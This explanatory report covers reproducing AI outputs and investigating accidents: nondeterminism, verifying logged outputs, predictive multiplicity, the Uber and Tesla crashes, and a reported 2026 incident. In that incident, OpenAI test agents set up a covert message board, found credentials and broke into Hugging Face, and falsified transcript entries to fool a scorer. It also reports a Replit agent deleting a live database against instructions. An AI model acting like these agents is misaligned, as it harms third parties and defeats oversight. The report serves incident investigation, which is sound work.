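Gond and colleagues propose generating tokens normally and then recomputing them in groups of a fixed size, which keeps the order of addition constant. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch and regenerates the rest. It checks only the requests that users mark, and in the 11-request test it still produced 911 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues instead process each prompt alone and then pad every batch with dummy entries to one fixed size. On three large models, this gave 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than batch-invariant kernels.

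These results weaken the argument that exact repetition is too expensive to offer, at least for the small share of requests that decide something about a person. But Zhao and colleagues' guarantee excludes reruns on a different type of chip, with different kernel versions, in another number format or with the model divided differently among chips. A provider that kept a model's weights but replaced its hardware might therefore be unable to repeat an old output token for token. Without special measures, repetition can fail even within a single setup. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes 20 repeat runs with a fixed model and input, of which 16 matched the original exactly.

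### Inputs that nobody typed

An exact rerun also needs the exact input, part of which the user may never see. For example, many systems insert the current date into the system prompt. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same test questions under every date in 2024 and held everything else fixed. The correct answers did not depend on the date, but a model's accuracy differed between its best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics problems. No date was consistently better than the others.

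Those figures compare the extremes of a year, so two ordinary days differ by less. For one small model, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78 per cent of its average accuracy, compared with 0.61 per cent across batch sizes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 twice a day for a week. OpenAI adds the date for this model on its own servers. Scores from the same day were always identical, but scores from different days varied by up to 4 per cent.

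When a model's input includes the current date, someone who reruns a refused application a week later could get an approval and wrongly conclude that the provider has changed the model. A lender that runs its own model can avoid this mistake by restoring the old date from its logs. If a hosted service adds the date itself, the customer may be unable to see or change it.

### Exact, statistical and decision-level reproducibility

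Investigators don't always need a rerun to produce identical text. *Exact* reproducibility means a rerun gives the same tokens in the same order. *Statistical* reproducibility means many reruns give the same distribution of outputs, so an error rate of 5 per cent stays at 5 per cent. *Decision-level* reproducibility means every rerun leads to the same outcome in the respects that matter, even if the wording differs.

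*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) offers a precise way to make the decision-level comparison. It calls two results, y and y′, *process-equivalent* if they agree on every property that later steps use. This is written π(y) = π(y′), where π(y) stands for those properties of y. For a coding agent, the properties might include how the code behaves in tests, which files the agent changed and what other software the new code depends on. For a loan, they would include the decision, the amount and the interest rate.

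Mandl and colleagues want the list of properties fixed before the run. This is a good rule for investigations too, because a company that draws up the list afterwards can leave out whatever differed. The list should also include the reasons for a refusal. If a lender's system refuses an applicant for low income in one run and for a short credit history in another, the applicant has a different claim to contest each time, even though the decision is the same.

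A model can be statistically reproducible without giving the same output every time. If it rejects a particular application in 37 per cent of runs, month after month, its behaviour is stable overall, but the applicant's result still depends on chance.

### A disputed file, run 100 times

Suppose the lender restores the original weights, input, date and settings and runs the refused application 100 times, with a new seed each time. The model rejects it 37 times. Another 100 runs might give 33 rejections or 42, so the lender should report a range. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the 95 per cent interval as

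(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.37), n is the number of runs (100) and z is 1.96. The result is 0.375 ± 0.093, so the rejection rate lies between about 28 and 47 per cent.

The whole range is below 50 per cent, so the model would accept this application more often than not. The applicant can fairly say that the contents of the file did not settle the outcome and that a second run would probably have gone the other way. Because the model refuses this application in roughly one run out of three, the recorded refusal can be explained without tampering or malfunction.

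The 100 runs cannot show why the original run ended in refusal, since the 37 rejections may rest on different lines of reasoning. They also cannot show that the refusal was wrong, because a careful human assessor might refuse too and the 63 approvals might be the errors. Detecting bias requires other applicants' results or a paired test, which these runs do not provide. The interval covers only chance variation between runs. If the lender has restored the wrong version of the model or left out a document retrieved at the time, the interval describes a different system, and more runs will not correct that error.

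If none of the 100 runs had ended in rejection, the lender could have ruled out a rejection rate above about 3 per cent (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), but not a lower one. On a fully deterministic server, 100 runs with the same seed would all give the same answer, so they would count as only one observation.

When runs split like this, it would be better for a person to decide. A lender could make the decision less random by taking the majority verdict of several runs, but with a rejection rate of 37 per cent, a majority of five would still reject this application about 27 per cent of the time.

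### Measuring variability or suppressing it

Joshi and colleagues object to making exact repetition the main goal because a language model, they argue, defines a distribution over possible answers, and insisting on one fixed answer per question hides that distribution. If a tester runs each prompt once at temperature zero, a model may look safe even though a harmful answer turns up in a small share of ordinary runs. In their experiments, single deterministic runs underestimated such rare failures, as well as failures that appeared when someone reworded an instruction. They want developers to sample many answers to each prompt and measure how much they vary. With the disputed loan file, for example, the lender might have got the same answer in all 100 runs at temperature zero and never learned that the case was close.

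But investigators can remove rounding noise and still sample. With batch-invariant kernels, they can run a case with 1,000 different seeds, see how the outputs vary, and then repeat run 412 exactly to find out what went wrong. The objection applies strongly to testing with one answer per question, which is a choice about sampling, but much less to controlling the order of addition. Joshi and colleagues themselves consider exact repetition extremely valuable for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and for some scientific audits. Gond and colleagues would offer exact repetition only for requests that need it.

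An investigator needs to reproduce a run exactly to study what happened in it, and to sample many outputs to learn how often the same thing happens. Exact reproduction is difficult in practice because the provider has to log the seed and use a slower method before anyone knows which run will matter.

### Asking a provider's model months later

OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a *system fingerprint*, a code that helps them notice changes to the system behind a model's name. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" outputs. Customers can also request a model by its dated version name, and OpenAI says it won't change such a *pinned* model in ways that affect its outputs. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) note that how far this holds in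 practice remains to be shown.

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published research on large language models, starting with 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 69 papers that used OpenAI's models, 18 came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of those 18 studies could be run. The researchers repeated four of the five studies 30 times and the fifth 15 times. They could not fully reproduce any of them, though two held up in part. One paper had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 per cent of a set of Python programs into other programming languages, but the repetitions gave figures between 45.6 and 55.3 per cent.

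Changes to the models explain only some of these failures. The translation paper doesn't specify which dated version of GPT-4 was used, so the repetition may have run a different one. Missing files hampered six of the 18 studies, and so did unlisted software versions. Retired models affected at least four, and this was the only problem that better record-keeping by the researchers could not have solved. Hosted models also differ in how deterministic their outputs are. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) compared nine models at seven providers and found a 5.8-fold spread.

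A customer can watch for drift by sending the same test inputs at regular intervals and comparing the results, but small samples reveal only large changes. Suppose the disputed file is rejected in 37 of 100 runs in March and 50 of 100 in June. Even if nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, points out that an outsider's statistical tests of a closed model can only compare the service with its own past. They can show that something changed, but they can't identify the model behind either set of answers.

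### Checking a logged output by regenerating it

A third party with a trusted copy of the weights can also check whether a logged output came from the model named in the log. This matters even when nobody is cheating. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that, at some companies hosting the open-weight model Kimi K2, the model's tool calls were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to those of a reference version. They also describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It kept the software from selecting the most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

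Their method works as follows:

1. The provider logs the prompt, the output, the settings and the seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged output through the trusted copy in one pass. This gives the model's score for every possible token at every position.
3. From the seed, the verifier recreates the random number that the provider's software added to each score. In this common way of sampling, the token with the highest total wins. The total is s + T × g, where s is the model's score, T the temperature and g the random number.
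4. At each position, the verifier compares the logged token with the one that wins in the recomputation. If they differ, the gap between their totals measures how serious the mismatch is.
5. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of runs known to be correct.

In tests on three open-weight models, over 98 per cent of tokens matched. Rounding accounts for the mismatches, and at those points there were typically only two or three candidate tokens. The method tolerates mismatches because the verifier continues from the logged text, so one mismatch doesn't affect the tokens after it. An ordinary rerun continues from its own output, so one mismatch can change everything that follows. If 98 per cent of tokens matched and mismatches were independent, a 300-token answer would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of matching throughout (0.98^300 ≈ 0.002).

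A slightly misconfigured model often matches on more than 95 per cent of tokens, so a high match rate isn't enough to identify the model. The verifier also needs to measure the size of the mismatches and average them over enough text. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the correct model from a copy with its weights compressed to four bits each. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A one-word refusal would give the verifier almost no text to compare, so the lender should log the model's chain of thought too.

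The check also weakens when the verifier's equipment differs from the provider's. For one of the three models, a check that allowed for different types of chip missed small faults, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of the stated 1.0, unless the verifier gave more weight to rare large gaps. If the provider supplies no seed, the verifier can still calculate how probable the logged tokens were under the model. Detecting some faults this way takes five to ten times as much text, and a dishonest provider can defeat the method by adjusting the temperature. Outsiders cannot run the check if the model's weights are closed. A successful check shows only that the output fits the model and the logged input, so the regenerated tokens will still match if a clerk entered the wrong income.

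Other methods require less from the provider or provide stronger proof. Where reference weights exist, a customer can compare a set of answers from the service with a set from the reference model. *From Models to Services* describes one such test, which used about ten samples per prompt and detected various distortions with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a similar comparison using one-token answers. These tests examine the current service, so they can't authenticate an output from last year.

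A cryptographic proof made at the time could do that without giving the verifier the weights, so it could support version attestation, but these proofs are still slow to produce. In *Seal, Then Sample*, running and proving a single inference of a model with 70 billion weights took about 13.9 hours.

### Training the model again

If the weights are gone, a developer may offer to train the model again from the same data, but this will usually produce a different model. Training typically starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Some training operations, unlike those that generate text, also add numbers in whatever order the processors finish. The new model may be just as accurate overall and still reach a different result for a particular person, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*.

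*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined eight datasets and considered every model that performed within 1 per cent of the best one. Depending on the dataset, between 4 and 53 per cent of people received conflicting predictions from these models.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. They built 78 possible replacements with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two of these models, picked at random, agreed about a given person 91 per cent of the time, but for about 30 per cent of people, at least one of the 78 disagreed with the others. Most of these people had scores close to the cut-off.

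For someone in that 30 per cent, the result depends on which of 78 equally defensible models the prison service happens to install. Exact reproducibility does not protect that person, because the installed model can return the same result on every rerun. A bank has a similar problem if it refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the bank then has a harder time justifying its choice of model.

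Conflicting predictions can also affect some groups more than others. In one of the 2019 datasets, on violent reoffending, 72.9 per cent of African-Americans received them, compared with 37.2 per cent of white people. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) argues that such a disparity in hiring should count as discrimination under Canadian law.

Any cut-off will leave some people close to it, and human assessors disagree about borderline cases too. It is also unclear how much disagreement between models affects final decisions when staff treat the score as advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research had largely not tested this.

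Because of multiplicity, an investigator can't conclude that the old model was faulty just because one retrained model approves the disputed loan. Training 50 models and counting how many refuse it is more informative. If 49 refuse, the outcome probably stems from the data and the training method, and if 25 do, it was largely due to chance in training.

Singh and Castillo propose resolving the doubt in the prisoner's favour by giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. In their test, this wrongly flagged 27.8 per cent of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0 per cent for the basic version of their scoring model. But it missed 31.1 per cent of those who did reoffend, up from 17.0 per cent. RisCanvi missed 84.3 per cent of them.

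## Reconstructing an accident from its records

Rerunning a case shows how a system tends to behave. After an accident, people also need to know what happened on one occasion, which nobody may be able to run again because a person has died or the company has withdrawn the model. The investigator then works from records. Transport investigators have done this for decades, and their procedure needs few changes for AI systems:

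1. *Fix the timeline.* Put the entries from every log, camera and witness on one clock, and note how far each time could be wrong.
2. *Establish what the system perceived and decided at each moment.* For a car, this means the objects it detected and the path it planned. For an agent, it means the text it received, its reasoning and its commands.
3. *Find where events left the intended course.* This takes a statement of what should have happened, such as a design document or the agent's instructions.
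4. *Separate technical from organisational causes.* A wrong classification is technical, while a decision to test with fewer staff is organisational.
5. *Estimate what is missing from the record*, and whether it could change the conclusion.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in November 2019. From Uber's logs, it reconstructed the last six seconds:

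| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | None |
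| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Steering no longer possible; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and starts to slow |

The sensors detected her in good time, 5.6 seconds before impact, which at 44 mph (71 km/h) is about 110 metres. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop false alarms from causing hard braking. An ordinary crash recorder would have shown only that the car slowed too late.

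The organisational findings came from other evidence, including interviews, company policies and a camera facing the operator. The operator had spent much of the trip looking down at her phone. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier and rarely checked the recordings of its operators. It had also disabled the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

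The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. That ranking depends on accepting Uber's design, which left emergency braking to the operator. Judged against that design, events went wrong when she looked away, but if the design itself was unreasonable, they went wrong months earlier. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge the company.

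### Crash data in the Tesla case

The NTSB had Uber's logs early on, but in a Florida lawsuit against Tesla, the parties disputed whether the data existed. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

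*The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the package. A specialist working for the lawyers then recovered traces from the car's computer showing that Tesla's servers had received the package, and Tesla found it on those servers. The company denied hiding anything and called the episode a mistake.

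The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the software had detected the obstacles ahead but neither braked nor warned McGee. Tesla answered that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the speed control, and that no car at the time would have prevented the crash. The jury in Miami held McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The data helped to establish what the software had detected, but to divide responsibility the jury also had to judge whether Tesla should have let Autopilot run on that kind of road.

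The case also offers a practical way to estimate gaps in the records. Computers usually log when they create, send or delete a file, and the log entry may outlast the file. Investigators can compare the files mentioned in the logs with those the company has handed over.

### Simulating a different outcome

A timeline shows the order of events, but not which of them affected the outcome. In a *counterfactual simulation*, an investigator adjusts a computer simulation of the crash until its positions and speeds match the records. The investigator then changes one thing, such as when the vehicle braked, reruns the simulation and compares the outcomes. Repeating this with slightly different assumptions shows how much the result depends on them.

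A rough version for Tempe needs only school physics. A car that brakes at rate *a* over distance *d* slows from speed *u* to √(u² − 2ad). When the one-second delay began, the SUV was moving at about 19.2 metres per second, about 23 metres from Herzberg. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is firm but well within a car's ability, would have cut the impact speed to about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h, compared with roughly 63 km/h in the real crash. The car would have stopped more than 20 metres short of her if it had braked at the same rate from the moment the software first labelled her a bicycle. Removing the delay would have made the crash less severe, but preventing it by braking alone would have required an earlier correct prediction.

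Volvo, which built the SUV, ran more detailed simulations with the factory emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, according to the NTSB report. The runs differed in how she moved, and nobody can know what she would have done if the car had braked. She might have stopped, or she might have walked clear if the car had arrived half a second later.

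Companies also use the method to compare their software with human drivers. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's driverless software in place of the people involved. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided all 52 collisions. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent. Waymo ran this study on its own software, and outsiders can't repeat it without that software.

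A more recent case shows how much an investigator's conclusion can depend on which event they change in the reconstruction. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo reported that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Based on its model of human reactions, it also said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school at that hour.

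Waymo compared different drivers at the same approach speed. An investigator can instead vary the speed. If the car braked equally hard from the same point, the same formula gives √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph as the maximum speed from which it could have stopped before reaching the child, so a car approaching at 15 mph would have stopped in time. This simple calculation assumes the child would have run out to the same spot, but it shows how the software could have reacted faster than a person and still have been driving too fast for the street.

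### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Investigators of agent accidents use the trace in place of sensor data, but it can be far too long for people to read. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In its own forensic work, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did but not why, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

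OpenAI then let in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

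The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages, and some found a way to leave messages in it. About 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
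|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to the package store, where agents are already leaving messages |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy agent traffic causes an outage; OpenAI investigates and replaces the store, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts testing |
| 8 July, evening | An agent sets up the main message board |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet |
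| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent reads files from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:00 | Another agent runs its own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access |

The investigators had to estimate most of these times, because the transcripts gave only approximate starts and ends. They looked for moments when an agent received the real time, such as in a server's reply, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and predicted it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is a poor measure of accuracy in stretches with few of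 them.

Reading the reasoning text changed the account of why the attack happened. The Decoder had reported that the agents were after the benchmark's solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could already work out the hidden codes within hours of setting up the board. But in their reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained a code by the wrong route. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so submitting the codes would have been enough to pass. An investigator who had only the commands could not have discovered this false assumption.

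It is harder to say at what point events stopped going as intended. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. They then came into contact through the shared store. But the misuse of the store had begun by 26 June, and OpenAI knew of a problem there by 5 July, so the decision to restart on 7 July is as much a part of the sequence as the agents' actions.

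The METR and Redwood report does not assess that decision, so the evidence on organisational causes comes from journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to warn about weak security, and that executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The emails establish that executives were warned, but not that the measures the two employees wanted would have stopped this attack.

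### Estimating the gaps in the record

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 selected transcripts. To check their coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later matched six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen with a simple text search for use of the board.

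When the investigators repeated the test on the combined set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. They concluded that agents in the set produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it. For a sample of 100, Wilson's formula gives ranges of about 95 to 99.8 per cent for the first figure and 86 to 97 per cent for the second.

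This kind of test requires few resources, and here its results persuaded a company to hand over most of the relevant evidence. But it can find only the gaps that its sample covers. This one would have missed any agent that took part without posting on the board, and the investigators found some communication through other channels.

A complete transcript can also be false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had falsified entries to misstate a command or its result. The falsifications that investigators noticed were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people. More skilful falsification would be harder to spot and may have been missed. Investigators can check a suspect transcript against records that the agent could not reach, such as the victim's server logs.

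Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read everything. They used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 in usage credits that OpenAI provided free. These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to write summaries from the point of view of the agent under study. One summary did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a misleadingly harmless description.

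GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them deliberately. Having another company's model repeat a sample of the work would have been a useful check. The main sequence of events is better supported, because it also fits the messages on the board and Hugging Face's own timeline. Counts that depend on an AI reader's judgment, such as the number of agents that joined the attack, are less reliable.

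### The dispute over independence

OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30.

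Wijk and colleagues took no payment and stand by their conclusions. They write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report mentions. They praise the company for inviting them back twice and supplying more data. They also acknowledge that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they kept in mind that a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again.

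In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI left out what it knew about earlier message boards, which agents had set up on public websites while doing harmless web searches. Researchers later revealed these boards. Mowshowitz infers from visits by OpenAI's internet addresses to one of the sites that the company knew of them before the Hugging Face attack. If so, the investigators were assessing whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour without knowing that similar behaviour had appeared on ordinary tasks.

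The limits on scope barely weaken the report's account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, because the investigators had nearly all the transcripts from that period. The limits matter much more for any claim about causes or frequency.

Other companies have also detected incidents late. Anthropic took about two months to discover the false police tip, according to its October 2026 account of unintended actions by its models, and OpenAI took at least a week. Each incident reached an outside organisation that could have raised the alarm. If an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, the developer may be the only one able to notice.

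### What public records of incidents leave out

Most agent accidents never receive an investigation like this one, and the public learns of them from news stories and security notices. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected such reports from 2022 to September 2026 in *The Agent Incident Registry*. After merging duplicates among 602 candidates, they had 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In 184 of them, somebody suffered real harm. Most of the others are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported before anyone exploited them.

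The registry is useful for finding similar cases and gaps in safety tests. It has 92 records of failures that involved no attacker. In one, an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. InjecAgent, a widely used security test, has 1,054 cases, all triggered by an attacker. A developer whose agent passed that test would have learned nothing about accidents like PocketOS's.

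The records are much weaker on causes. For 390 of the 487, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked or failed. None of the 487 has information on the tools an agent could use. These kinds of detail mattered most at PocketOS.

Nobody can calculate failure rates from the registry, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Among records in which a generative system acted, 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8 per cent for assistants. This gap mostly reflects how each kind of case becomes public, so it is not good evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Most of the assistant records are researchers' reports of weaknesses, which rarely involve harm. Among failures with no attacker, harm occurred in 13 of 16 records for fully autonomous agents, 16 of 17 for semi-autonomous ones and all four for assistants.

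Kumar and colleagues themselves warn against such calculations. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they select and label incidents. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the registry has no measure of how often two independent readers would agree.

### Who may investigate

The NTSB can subpoena records, and it doesn't regulate carmakers or need their invitation to investigate. METR and Redwood had only the access OpenAI granted. Reporting laws for AI do little to close this gap, because they mainly require developers to notify the authorities, and many incidents fall below the reporting thresholds.

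California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI.

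Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that cause death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. Providers must report as soon as they establish a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider then investigates its own system. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which helps preserve evidence. Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but as GovAI points out, EU rules do not require an independent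 investigation.

GovAI makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

- Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
- Include incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions to its source.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
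- Test "safe harbor" arrangements, which give legal protection to developers that report early and candidly.
- Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so and share the lessons across the industry.

With better attribution, Hugging Face could have learned sooner whose agents were on its servers. The second recommendation matters because the agents were taking part in an internal evaluation that involved no customers. The third would make the largest difference, since an investigator with legal authority could set the dates and questions without the company's agreement.

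METR has its own list of what an investigation should answer, as The Decoder reports. It begins with which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. It then asks whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The remaining questions are whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly and whether the planned fixes would address its causes. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its investigators at OpenAI had much less access than the list calls for:

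| Access METR wants | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Remove parts of the training data and measure the effect | Out of scope |

Developers have understandable reasons to limit what they share with investigators. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, and it is risky to switch a model back on when it has just helped break into another company. Collecting evidence also takes engineers away from containing the damage, and anything outsiders write may be used in a lawsuit. OpenAI cited intellectual property for most of its redactions and said assembling all the data the investigators first proposed would take substantial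 additional time.

These reasons justify some restrictions better than others. OpenAI protected its secrets by showing the investigators unredacted transcripts on its premises and limiting what they could publish. The same arrangement could have covered the earlier message boards. The research model is encrypted rather than deleted, so an investigator with the necessary authority could still run it in isolation. US transport law offers a precedent for addressing the fear of lawsuits. In a damages case, courts can admit the factual reports of NTSB investigators, but not the NTSB's conclusions about the accident's cause. A similar rule for AI would let engineers speak more freely about what went wrong, while still giving the people harmed the facts they need to bring a claim.

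## Testing causes by replaying a failed run

After putting an agent's actions in order, an investigator still has to find out which of them caused the failure. Reading the trace gives only a hypothesis, because the trace records what happened in one run, not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a customer service agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays a customer the wrong amount at step 40. Skipping the policy may have caused the error, but the agent might have miscalculated the refund even if it had read the policy.

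Replay tests the hypothesis by changing one thing, much as a counterfactual simulation does for a car crash:

1. Restore the agent's context and surroundings to their state just before the suspect step.
2. Replace the agent's action at that step with a different one.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own to the end.
4. Repeat this several times, because the agent's later steps vary from run to run, and count the successes.
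5. Do the same again with the original action, and compare the two counts.

### Naming the faulty step from the trace

In much of the research on agent failures, a person or a model reads the trace and names the faulty step without testing that hypothesis. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent language-model systems. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and explained their choice. A diagnostic method is counted as right if it names the same step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original paper's best result as about 25 per cent on failures of automatically generated systems and 9 per cent on those of hand-built ones. Later methods have reached 52 and 29 per cent.

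Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this in *AGENTRX* by giving more evidence to the model that reads the trace. Their tool, AgentRx, generates rules from the descriptions of the agent's tools, any company policy and the earlier steps of the run, then checks each step against the rules and logs every violation. For example, if a shop's database returns a list of T-shirts and the agent tells the customer that 11 are available, AgentRx checks that number by recounting the list. A language model then reads the trace and the log and identifies the *critical failure*, the first failure from which the agent does not recover.

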